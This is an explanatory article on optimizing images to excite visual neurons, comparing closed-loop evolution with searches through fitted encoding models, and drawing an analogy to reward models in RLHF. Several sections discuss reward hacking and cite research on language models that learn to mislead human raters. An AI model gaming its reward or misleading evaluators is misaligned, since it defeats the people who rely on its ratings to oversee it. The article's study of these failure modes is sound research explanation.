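# Images optimized to excite the brain, and what they show about reward hacking

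## Predicted responses, measured responses and reward models

Visual neuroscientists sometimes use computers to make images that excite one neuron, or one small region of the brain, more strongly than photographs do. They can show pictures to an animal or a person, record the response, and generate new pictures from the ones that worked best. Or they can fit a statistical model that predicts the response to any picture, then run an optimization program that alters a picture until the predicted response stops rising. The second method saves a lot of recording time, but the program may produce a picture that the model wrongly predicts will excite the brain strongly.

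Developers of AI systems run the same risk when they train a system to score well on a reward model, a model fitted to human judgements. The system can learn to produce bad output that scores well, which is called reward hacking. The brain experiments are interesting here because researchers can show the optimized image to the same subject and measure whether the brain responds as predicted.

### What counts as a response

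Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes per second. An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from a single cell or a small cluster of neighbours. The rate changes from moment to moment, so experimenters summarize it as one number per image. For example, Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, recorded from monkeys and averaged the rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appeared.

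Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses, so the signal rises with activity. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) reviews comparisons in which the human signal grew in proportion to firing rates recorded from monkeys, but also evidence that neural activity other than spiking contributes to the signal. The signal is also coarse. It unfolds over seconds, and in the first visual area of the cortex the response to a small stimulus spreads over about 3.5 millimetres.

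An fMRI scan divides the brain into small boxes of tissue called voxels and records one number for each voxel at each time point. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of scans that many encoding models are built on, voxels are 1.8 millimetres on each side. A voxel that size contains a great many neurons, so the image that maximizes its response may not maximize the response of any single neuron in it.

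Three brain areas come up repeatedly in this research. In V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals, neurons respond to edges at particular orientations. V4, further along the same pathway, contains neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's outline. At the far end is inferotemporal cortex, where neurons take in a larger part of the scene and respond to complex shapes, including faces. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a progression of scales, with small features serving as parts of larger ones.

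Researchers name several regions of the human brain after the category of picture that excites them: the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA), the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the visual word form area (VWFA). The VWFA lies on the left side of the brain and, according to *Localization and Functional Characterization of an Occipital Visual Word form Sensitive Area*, responds more to words than to line drawings, checkerboards or geometric symbols. To find such a region in a person, experimenters run a localizer, a separate scan in which the person views blocks of pictures from different categories. They then keep the voxels that respond more strongly to one category than to the rest, by a statistical margin they choose. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, used areas defined by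 a t-value above 2, while *Visuospatial computations vary by category and stream* required a value above 3.

An area is therefore called a "face area" because it responded more to faces than to the few other categories tested. That comparison doesn't establish which of all possible images would excite the area most. Van Dyck and colleagues add that even the most selective voxels in these areas carry information about several features, including some outside the preferred category.

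### How researchers fit an encoding model

An encoding model predicts a measured response from the stimulus. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the usual approach for fMRI, which uses a separate model for every voxel. The approach grew out of older work on single neurons (Gallant Lab, 2025) and also suits other kinds of brain recording.

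The method needs a lot of data. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions, with repeats so that researchers could average out some of the noise.

The next step is to turn each photograph into numbers. A common choice is to take a neural network already trained for another purpose, such as recognizing objects, run the photograph through it, and record the activity of its internal units. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights are not adjusted to fit the brain data. The result is a list of features, written $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$. This list can be very long. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used roughly 78,000 features for each of its stimuli, which were movie clips.

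The predicted response is a weighted sum of these features, $\hat f(x) = \beta^\top \phi(x)$, and fitting the model means finding the weights $\beta$. With more weights than images, ordinary least squares can usually reproduce the training responses perfectly, noise included, and in endlessly many ways. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a charge for large weights. It minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \beta^\top \phi(x_i)\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert^2,$$

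where $y_i$ is the measured response to image $i$. The solution is $\beta = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$, with $X$ a table holding one row of features per image and $I$ the identity matrix. A larger $\alpha$ pulls the weights towards zero. To choose it, researchers repeatedly set aside part of the training data and see which value predicts that part best. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* tried 15 values between 1 and ten billion for each voxel.

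The researchers then test the finished model on held-out images, photographs that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. No model can reach a perfect correlation, since the same photograph shown twice gives two somewhat different responses. So they estimate a noise ceiling, the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain, and divide by it. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) uses a formula that, when every test image appears $n$ times, reduces to

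$$NC = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n},$$

with $s$ the voxel's signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose $s = 1$ and each image appears three times. The ceiling is then 0.75. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the measured responses has a squared correlation of 0.36, and its score is 0.36/0.75, or 0.48.

That figure is realistic. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte, 2025), ridge regression on the features of one pretrained network accounted for between 37 and 56 per cent of the explainable variance, depending on the person. The paper's own, more elaborate readout did somewhat better. Even on ordinary photographs, then, a respectable encoding model fails to predict about half of the explainable variance.

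The held-out score is also an average over photographs much like those in the fitting data, so it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for off-distribution images, meaning images unlike those data. The data also don't determine a single model. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* fitted 80 different pretrained networks to each person's responses in each of two regions, and nothing in the fitting procedure ensures that any two of these models agree on images unlike photographs. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a voxel's weights as the combination of features that would drive its measured activity hardest. This is mathematically true of the predicted response, at least among feature vectors of a given magnitude, but applying it to the measured response is an extrapolation, possibly a large one.

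### The search in symbols

An image generator is a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image $x = G(z)$. Wang and Ponce used a generator whose codes have 4,096 numbers. Searching over codes instead of pixels avoids the vast majority of pixel arrangements, which look like static.

Write $f(x)$ for the measured response to image $x$, averaged over repeats, and $\hat f(x)$ for the response that an encoding model predicts. The two searches are then

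$$\max_z f(G(z)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_z \hat f(G(z)).$$

In practice, the measured response $f$ and the predicted response $\hat f$ have to be optimized very differently. Each evaluation of $f$ requires showing a picture to a living brain. The result is noisy and comes without a gradient, so it doesn't reveal how a small change to the picture would alter the response. The search therefore uses closed-loop evolution, in which each round of images is bred from those that drew the strongest measured responses in earlier rounds. The predicted response is a formula that a computer can evaluate as many times as needed. Because every step from $z$ to $\hat f$ is differentiable, the computer can also calculate which small change to $z$ raises the prediction fastest. Repeating that step many times, a method called activation maximization, produces an image and a prediction of the brain's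 response to it.

The last symbol, $V(x)$, stands for what the person running the search wants from the image. Sometimes they want only a strong response, in which case $V = f$ by definition. Often they want something else. For example, a neuroscientist may want the image to reveal which feature a neuron detects in everyday vision, and may seek a strong response only as a means of finding that feature.

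If all three quantities sat on one scale, the error of relying on the prediction would split exactly in two:

$$\hat f(x) - V(x) = \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - V(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gap between $\hat f$ and $f$, where the predictor is wrong about the response. The second is the gap between $f$ and $V$, where the response is the wrong target. In practice, the three quantities rarely share a scale (spikes per second can't be converted into insight, for example), so we compare rankings instead. The predictor fails when $\hat f$ and $f$ rank two images in opposite orders, and the target fails when $f$ and $V$ do.

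Optimization tends to seek out the first gap, and a short piece of algebra shows why. Let $e(x) = \hat f(x) - f(x)$ be the predictor's error, $\hat x$ the image with the highest predicted response, and $x^*$ the image with the highest measured response. By definition $\hat f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x^*)$, and rearranging gives

$$e(\hat x) - e(x^*) \;\ge\; f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\ge\; 0.$$

So whenever the search through the model finds an image with a weaker measured response than was possible, the model overestimates the response to $\hat x$, relative to $x^*$, by at least the amount lost. The inequality doesn't determine the size of the loss, which can be zero, but it means that the average error on photographs is a poor guide to the error at the end of a search. The same algebra covers the second gap, with $f$ in place of $\hat f$ and $V$ in place of $f$.

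In an everyday version, a father wants to cook a dinner that will keep his children healthy ($V$), but he can only observe how much they enjoy it ($f$). To avoid failed dinners, he uses an app, fitted to thousands of ratings, that predicts enjoyment from a recipe ($\hat f$), and he keeps adjusting a recipe to raise the prediction. Dishes with four cloves of garlic were rated higher than dishes with one, so the app gives its highest prediction to a dish with forty. The children spit it out, so $\hat f$ was high but $f$ was low. He then finds a recipe loaded with sugar and salt. The app correctly predicts that the children will love it, but it still isn't the healthy dinner he wanted. One taste revealed the problem with the garlic dish, but more tasting will never show that the second dish is unhealthy. He needs some other source of information about health for that.

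### Reward models and reward hacking

The same quantities appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making AI models behave as people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. For image generators, the preferences are typically choices between pictures.

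Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that correspond to $V$, $f$ and $\hat f$. The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer, and determining it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the rating that an ordinary evaluator gives under time pressure. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that rating, generally a reward model, used because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of training.

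| | Search for an exciting image | Training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat f(x)$ | response predicted by the encoding model | score from the reward model |
| $f(x)$ | measured firing rate or blood-oxygen signal | rating from a person who sees the output |
| $V(x)$ | what the experimenter wants from the image | what the developers want from the output |
| What the optimizer changes | the code $z$, with $G$ fixed | the weights of the generating model |

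As the bottom row shows, researchers in a brain experiment usually search for one image at a time, whereas RLHF changes the generator itself to raise the average score of its outputs.

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition. They use the term more strictly, for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite orders. For example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point, but its proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (one point to zero) but lower on the true reward (one point to two). The researchers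 also proved that if the robot can behave in any way, including partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant.

By such a strict standard, almost any encoding model would also count as hackable, so an experimenter would learn little from the label. It matters more whether an actual search reaches images on which $\hat f$ and $f$ disagree, and how much response it loses there. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to this concern. People adopt a proxy because it correlates with the true goal on ordinary behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimization breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than ordinary behaviour would have. The held-out test of an encoding model measures the same kind of correlation, with natural photographs in place of ordinary behaviour. Natural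 photographs are also the baseline for success, since a superstimulus is an image that produces a larger response than any photograph in a stated set.

When a predicted score is optimized, the true quantity often rises at first. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. Overoptimization means pushing a predicted score past the point where the true quantity stops rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the breakdown to strong optimization, which moves outputs into regions where the evaluator had few training examples. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can generalize badly even from correctly labelled data, so careful labelling does not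 guarantee protection.

Wang and colleagues treat everything between the true objective and the score as a single "proxy gap". Splitting it at $f$ is useful because the two parts need different remedies. More data and a better predictor can narrow the gap between $\hat f$ and $f$, but not the gap between $f$ and $V$, because even a flawless reward model would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues make a related point about harm. If only the reward model overrates an output, people who see it can recognize it as bad and reject it. If people overrate it too, only a check that doesn't rely on their ratings will reveal the problem. A thorough set of tests can serve as that check for a computer program, but it is much less obvious what would serve for an image that excites a neuron exactly as predicted.

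## Images evolved from a neuron's measured firing

Closed-loop evolution has to find a strong stimulus among an enormous number of possible images before the animal watching them loses interest. Even a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, allows about $10^{3010}$ images. Neuroscientists have therefore usually picked test images by hand, based on a hypothesis about what a brain area responds to, and they may have missed stronger stimuli they never thought to try.

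Charles Connor and his colleagues addressed this problem with a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a set of candidates, mixes and randomly alters the better ones, and then scores the offspring. In work published in 2008 and 2011, they scored candidate shapes by the firing of neurons in V4 and inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys. The search could produce only shapes built from a limited set of geometric parameters. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) credits Connor's group with pioneering the approach. Its method, XDream, replaces the geometric shapes with the output of an image generator.

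### One generation of the search

Other researchers had already trained the generator on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image 256 pixels on each side. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, it learned to reconstruct pictures from the internal activity of CaffeNet, an image-recognition network, and codes unlike those from its training can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. The search is therefore not limited to images that look like photographs.

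Each generation has five steps:

1. The generator turns 40 codes into 40 images. For the first generation, the researchers chose codes that produce blurry grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a small spot on a screen and receives a drop of water or juice for holding its gaze. Each image appears once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The researchers mix in 40 reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings.
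3. The program computes a score for each image: the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, minus the rate during the first 60 milliseconds, which serves as a baseline.
4. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation.
5. The program breeds 30 new codes. Each takes about 75 per cent of its numbers from one parent and 25 per cent from another. Every number then has a one-in-four chance of mutating, which means that the program adds a random amount to it, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

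Ponce and colleagues repeated this cycle for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the spot. A run of 250 generations includes 10,000 presentations of synthetic images.

The program chooses parents by a lottery weighted by the scores. Let $z_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which image $i$ scored above the mean of its generation. Its chance of becoming a parent is

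$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5\,z_j}}.$$

An image one standard deviation above the mean is about 1.65 times as likely to be selected as an average image. This preference is fairly mild, so codes with middling scores keep contributing. Because $z_i$ compares an image only with others in the same generation, the odds don't change if the neuron gradually fires less to every image by the same amount or the same proportion.

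### Results in monkeys

One successful run used a neuron in inferotemporal cortex labelled Ri-10. At the start, the neuron fired more to the reference images than to the grey textures. Ponce and colleagues fitted curves to its average response in each generation. Over the experiment, the curve for the synthetic images rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while the curve for the reference images fell by 15.5. The final images showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots. Searches with the same neuron on other days produced similar but not identical pictures. Some pictures also contained a stereotyped patch right of centre, which the researchers attributed to the generator rather than the neuron because it also appeared in simulated searches.

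Two days after the run, the researchers tested Ri-10 on 2,550 natural images and on the top synthetic image from each of the 210 generations, showing each picture 10 to 12 times. Synthetic images from late generations drew stronger responses than those from early ones, so the improvement persisted in new measurements. Five of the ten natural images that drew the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey, so the brown object with a spotted top may be a monkey too.

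The 46 experiments covered single neurons and small clusters of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal.

The comparison with natural images was closer. For each experiment, the researchers compared the highest response to any synthetic image with the highest response to any reference image. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the higher response in all but one of those. So the search almost always improved on its starting textures, but it clearly beat the reference images in only about half of the experiments.

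Those peaks came from single presentations, and the highest of many noisy readings is usually above the image's true rate. If 40 images all have a true rate of 50 spikes per second, and each reading varies around it with a standard deviation of 10, the highest reading will be about 72 on average. Each generation had as many reference images as synthetic ones, but late in a successful run most of the synthetic images evoke strong responses, whereas only a few of the reference images do. This gives the synthetic images more chances of a lucky high reading, so the 24 wins may overstate their advantage. The rise in 45 experiments is stronger evidence because it is based on the average of all 40 images in a generation. The retest of Ri-10 is also better evidence because it averaged repeated presentations.

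One recording site, Ge-7, responded more strongly to natural images than to synthetic ones. Its strongest responses were to photographs of a member of the animal-care staff who visited the monkeys every day in a protective mask and gown. The difference was small, averaging four spikes per second, or 3.7 per cent of the site's maximum rate. Ponce and colleagues describe this as one of the few experiments where natural images did better, but don't say whether it was the single significant exception. The image that evolved at Ge-7 looked somewhat like the masked person, so the search seems to have moved in the right direction but stopped a little short.

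The evolved images were related to how the same neurons responded to other pictures. In V1, where neurons are known to prefer particular orientations, the researchers ran six experiments at four recording sites and compared the orientations in the evolved images with each site's measured preference among simple striped patterns. The average correlation was 0.59, against 0.01 when they shuffled the data. For inferotemporal neurons in three animals, they used a recognition network to find photographs whose features were close to, moderately far from or very far from those of an evolved image. The closest photographs drew stronger measured responses than the other two groups, but weaker ones than the evolved images themselves.

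The method also works on a pooled signal. In three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used the average response across an array of up to 32 electrodes, spaced 0.4 millimetres apart, as the score. The average rose in all three. The share of individual sites with a significant rise was 61 per cent in one monkey, 93 per cent in another and 99.5 per cent in the third. The researchers suggest that the method could therefore be used with coarser measurements, including fMRI. The risk is that the average over a piece of tissue can rise while a large minority of its sites respond no more strongly than before, as the results from the first monkey suggest.

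### Adaptation

Neurons often fire less as similar stimuli repeat, which neuroscientists call adaptation. In a search that lasts hours, adaptation could hide an improvement in the images, and a change in the electrode's contact with the cell could look like an improvement. The researchers interleaved the reference images with the synthetic ones throughout, which helps to detect these problems because a drift in the recording would tend to show up in both sets.

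Ponce and colleagues found that responses to the reference images drifted little overall. The average change ranged from a fall of 11 spikes per second in one animal to a rise of 9 in another, and it was significant in 15 of the 46 experiments. These changes are small compared with the gains for the synthetic images. The synthetic images grow more alike as the search converges, so if a neuron adapts more to similar pictures, its response to them would be reduced more than its response to the varied reference images, and the measured gains would be underestimates. The researchers also had to discard some generations from three experiments, one because the recording of the single neuron had changed and the others because they had adjusted the threshold for counting a spike.

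### Tests on artificial units

Researchers can't show a monkey a million photographs to compare with an evolved image, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, ran the same kind of search on units inside image-recognition networks, which can process that many. The search used only one unit's activation for each image, not the network's weights or gradients. The program read this activation directly from the unit, without a fitted model in between, so it is the counterpart of a neuron's measured response.

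One unit in CaffeNet's output layer had learned to detect goldfish. The search presented it with 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20. Xiao and Kreiman compared the best image from the last generation with all 1,431,167 images in their ImageNet collection, and with a random sample of 10,000, the same number as in the search.

| Image shown to the goldfish unit | Activation | Relative to the best photograph |
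|---|---|---|
| Evolved in 10,000 presentations | 72.42 | 1.79 |
| Best of about 1.4 million ImageNet images | 40.55 | 1.00 |
| Best of 10,000 random ImageNet images | 30.67 | 0.76 |

The result held for most other units. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, including one trained on pictures of scenes instead of objects. Evolved images scored significantly higher than the best ImageNet image in every layer except the early layers of two networks. This is encouraging for work on the brain, but all these networks learned from photographs, as the generator did, and real neurons may be harder to excite with it.

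The goldfish unit may be able to reach an activation higher than 72.42. In the deeper layers, searches that started from a unit's 20 best photographs reached somewhat higher final activations than searches that started from random codes. A search from random codes evidently does not reach the maximum in those layers, at least within 10,000 presentations.

### What noise does to the search

Unlike a neuron, an artificial unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same image. To imitate a neuron's variability, Xiao and Kreiman treated the unit's activation as an average spike count and drew each observed count from a Poisson distribution with that average. A Poisson count with mean $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the noise as a share of the signal is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The noise is about 22 per cent of the signal at 20 spikes, which they considered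 realistic for a good stimulus, and about 45 per cent at 5 spikes.

The noise lowered the activations that the search achieved, but at 20 spikes the genetic algorithm still beat random sampling of photographs in four of the five layers tested. The exception was CaffeNet's output layer, which contains the goldfish unit. In the other four layers, even at 5 spikes, the algorithm found images that activated around half of the units more strongly than any image in ImageNet did.

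Showing each image several times and averaging the responses reduces noise, but it leaves fewer presentations for new images. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compared three search algorithms with the total fixed at 10,000 presentations. Repeating images helped only the algorithm that estimates a gradient from small differences between pairs of images. The genetic algorithm did not benefit, plausibly because it already uses many parents and scores a lucky image again if it survives into the next generation.

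Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA, finds images that excite units more strongly than the genetic algorithm's do, even when responses are noisy. Wang and Ponce (2022) compared the two algorithms in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*. CMA samples codes around a central one, scores them, and moves the centre towards a weighted average of the highest-ranked samples. Wang and Ponce added noise proportional to an artificial unit's response, then scored each search by the noise-free activation of the images it found, as a share of the highest activation any search reached for that unit. In the network's output layer, the genetic algorithm scored 0.31 without noise and 0.23 when the noise had a standard deviation of half the response. CMA fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.32, but still scored higher.

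They then ran both algorithms on neurons in two monkeys. They excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither algorithm produced a significant increase. In the other 12, the final measured responses were on average 44 per cent higher with CMA than with the genetic algorithm. The synthetic images of 2019 came from a genetic algorithm, so many of them probably drew much less firing than the best images the generator could produce, although their longer runs may have made up part of the difference. Some of the 21 undecided comparisons with natural images might have come out differently with a better search. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used CMA and counted a run as successful only if two consecutive blocks of images drew significantly more firing than the first two.

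### What makes an image a superstimulus

Let $N$ be a stated set of natural images. An image $x$ is a superstimulus for a neuron, relative to $N$, if

$$f(x) > \max_{n \in N} f(n),$$

where $f$ is the measured response averaged over repeats. Xiao and Kreiman use the same definition for artificial units, with the ImageNet collection as $N$.

Whether an image is a superstimulus depends on the set of photographs it is compared with. An image that gave the goldfish unit an activation of 35 would be a superstimulus relative to the random sample of 10,000 photographs but not relative to all of ImageNet. The ImageNet photograph that activates the unit most is also a superstimulus relative to that sample, though it is an ordinary picture of a goldfish. Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size, so a larger set raises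 the threshold slowly. The set's contents also matter. For units in the later layers, the highest activation was lower among photographs from ten random categories than among the same number of photographs drawn from all categories.

Experiments on monkeys use much smaller sets. Ponce and colleagues interleaved the synthetic images with a reference set of 108 pictures in some experiments and 2,550 in others. Margaret Livingstone, one of the researchers, told reporters that the evolved stimulus drives the cell "better than any natural stimulus we could guess at" (quoted in Medical Xpress, *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, 2019). The comparison therefore covers only natural images that the researchers thought to test. At site Ge-7, the photographs that beat the evolved image showed a person the monkey saw every day. If the researchers had not thought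 to include the animal-care staff, the evolved image might well have ranked first, and the site would have counted as another success for the search.

A superstimulus differs from an adversarial perturbation, though people sometimes confuse them because a search can produce either and both can look strange. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a given input that greatly changes a model's output. A superstimulus only has to produce a strong response and need not be close to any other image. Xiao and Kreiman point out that some attacks on networks with hidden weights use the same gradient-free algorithms as XDream, but those attacks search among tiny changes to an existing picture, while XDream searches everything the generator can produce.

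Some images don't fit clearly into either category. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) also used an evolutionary algorithm, with the classifier's own confidence that an image belonged to some class as the score. The resulting images were not small perturbations of existing ones, and people could not recognize them, yet the classifier assigned them to a class with high confidence. If their scores exceeded those of every photograph in a stated set, they would also qualify as superstimuli for the classifier's output units. They count as errors because the developers wanted high confidence to indicate an object that a person would also recognize. In the notation of the previous section, $f$ was high and $V$ was low. A neuron's firing has no agreed label to compare it with, so an odd-looking image that strongly excites the neuron is not by itself a mistake, though the experimenter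 may not learn anything about everyday vision from it.

### What a search without a predictor can exploit

Closed-loop evolution uses no $\hat f$, so it can't exploit the gap between $\hat f$ and $f$. Its score on a single presentation is

$$r(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise that differs from one presentation to the next. A model's error behaves differently. If an encoding model overestimates the response to an image, it will do so every time, and a search can follow that error step by step into worse and worse territory. Noise that averages to zero offers no such path. An image with a lucky reading may become a parent, but its descendants get new readings, and the luck doesn't carry over.

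Noise therefore mostly wastes effort. Wang and Ponce observe that if the readings contain no signal, each step of the search goes in a random direction, so the central code follows a random walk. An experimenter would notice because the average response would not rise. The danger is greater when someone picks the highest reading from a long run and reports it as the neuron's response to that image. Showing the image repeatedly on another day, as was done for Ri-10, solves that problem.

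Some of the rise in firing during a search might come from higher contrast alone. With the generator from the 2019 experiments, multiplying all the numbers in a code by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast, and neurons usually fire more to images with higher contrast. In Wang and Ponce's searches on artificial units, the squared length of the central code grew in proportion to the number of generations, as it would in a random walk. So even a search with very little guidance could drift towards images of higher contrast. Contrast can't explain why V1 sites evolved images with their preferred orientations, or why separate runs with Ri-10 converged on a similar brown object. But because contrast can also raise the final response, that response is not a pure measure of how well the search has identified a feature. A comparison with natural images of equal contrast would help to separate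 the effect of contrast from that of the feature.

The search also exploits the experimenters' choice of score. If they count spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds, a later response adds nothing to the score. Xiao and Kreiman list other possible scores, including synchronized firing among nearby neurons and a chosen pattern of activity across a population. XDream can optimize any of these that a computer can calculate during the experiment. We have no reason to expect different scores to produce the same image, and each image could be a genuine superstimulus for its own score.

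## Images optimized through a model of the brain, then tested on the brain

Closed-loop evolution can take thousands of presentations to find an image that strongly excites one neuron, and the search has to start again for the next. With encoding models, researchers can record many neurons at once, optimize a separate image for each by computer, and bring the animal back only to test the images.

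In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) optimized images through a model of V1 and tested them in V1 of five mice. They call the procedure an inception loop, but they went through the loop only once. They measured the responses to the optimized images but didn't use them to improve the images further, whereas closed-loop evolution would.

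### From recording to test

The procedure for each mouse has five steps:

1. On the first day, the mouse looks at 5,100 grey-scale photographs for half a second each, while free to run on a treadmill. The researchers show 100 of the photographs ten times to find out how reliably each neuron responds. The 6,000 presentations take about an hour and a half.
2. Meanwhile, a microscope records more than 2,000 neurons. The cells contain a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, so the measured response is an estimate of activity from light, not a count of spikes.
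3. Overnight, the researchers train a neural network to predict the response of every neuron to any photograph.
4. A gradient search through that network produces one image for each of 150 neurons.
5. Over the following days, the researchers find the same cells again and show them the optimized images and some comparison images, usually 20 times each.

Walker and colleagues trained the whole network on the mouse data, rather than fitting weights to the features of a frozen network. Its three main layers extract features that all the neurons share, and each neuron has its own weights for combining them. Other parts of the network correct for eye position, pupil size and running speed, because training a mouse to hold its gaze is impractical. On held-out photographs, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was about 78 per cent of the maximum that the noise in the recordings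 allowed.

### The gradient step

Walker and colleagues used no image generator. Their search changed the pixels directly, which was feasible because the network took small images of 64 by 36 pixels, or 2,304 numbers. The basic step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x \hat f(x_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \hat f$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the predicted response would rise if that pixel became brighter. The step size $\eta$ determines how much the image changes in each step. The search starts from random noise and repeats the step until the prediction stops rising.

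Without further restrictions, this search easily goes wrong. If a model neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\hat f(x) = w^\top x$, doubling the contrast of an image doubles the predicted response, so the search can keep raising the prediction forever without finding a better pattern. The gradient also tends to fill the image with fine grain that depends heavily on the random starting image.

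Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are restrictions that keep the search away from such solutions. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a version that can be written as

$$x_{t+1} = N\big(x_t + \eta\, S[\nabla_x \hat f(x_t)]\big), \qquad N(x) = 0.25\,\frac{x - \bar x}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}.$$

Here $S$ blurs the gradient to remove its finest detail, and $N$ resets the image to a mean of zero and a contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) of 0.25. A step can therefore raise the prediction only by changing the pattern. Ding and colleagues took the value 0.25 from the photographs used to fit the model, to keep the optimized images within the range of contrasts the model had learned from. They ran the search for 1,000 steps.

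In both mouse studies, the researchers also optimized the average prediction of four networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If network $k$ makes an error $e_k(x)$ for image $x$, the error of the average is $\frac{1}{4}\sum_k e_k(x)$. Averaging therefore shrinks a mistake that only one network makes to a quarter of its size, but does not reduce a mistake that all four make.

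Other regularizers favour images that still raise the prediction after a small change. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, a study of human fMRI, Shinkle and Lescroart randomly shifted the image, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent before each step. A pattern that raises the prediction only in one exact position therefore gains little. They also adjusted the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its individual pixels, which favours smooth patterns.

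### Measured responses in mouse V1

In the standard model, a V1 neuron's preferred stimulus is a Gabor patch, which is blurred stripes that fade out towards the patch's border. The optimized images looked different, and many contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes.

Walker and colleagues compared each neuron's measured response to its optimized image with its responses to four other images. The first came from a linear model fitted to the same data. The second was the Gabor patch with the highest predicted response. To find the third, they cropped 5,000 new photographs to the area of the optimized image, matched their brightness and contrast, and chose the one with the highest predicted response. The fourth was the same photograph, uncropped.

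| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The advantage over the linear model's images is partly due to how the researchers chose the neurons. From those that both models predicted reasonably well, they took the 150 per mouse for which the network most outperformed the linear model, so its images were most likely to do better on these neurons. The result shows that some neurons in mouse V1 respond more strongly to the network's images, but it probably overstates the advantage for a typical neuron.

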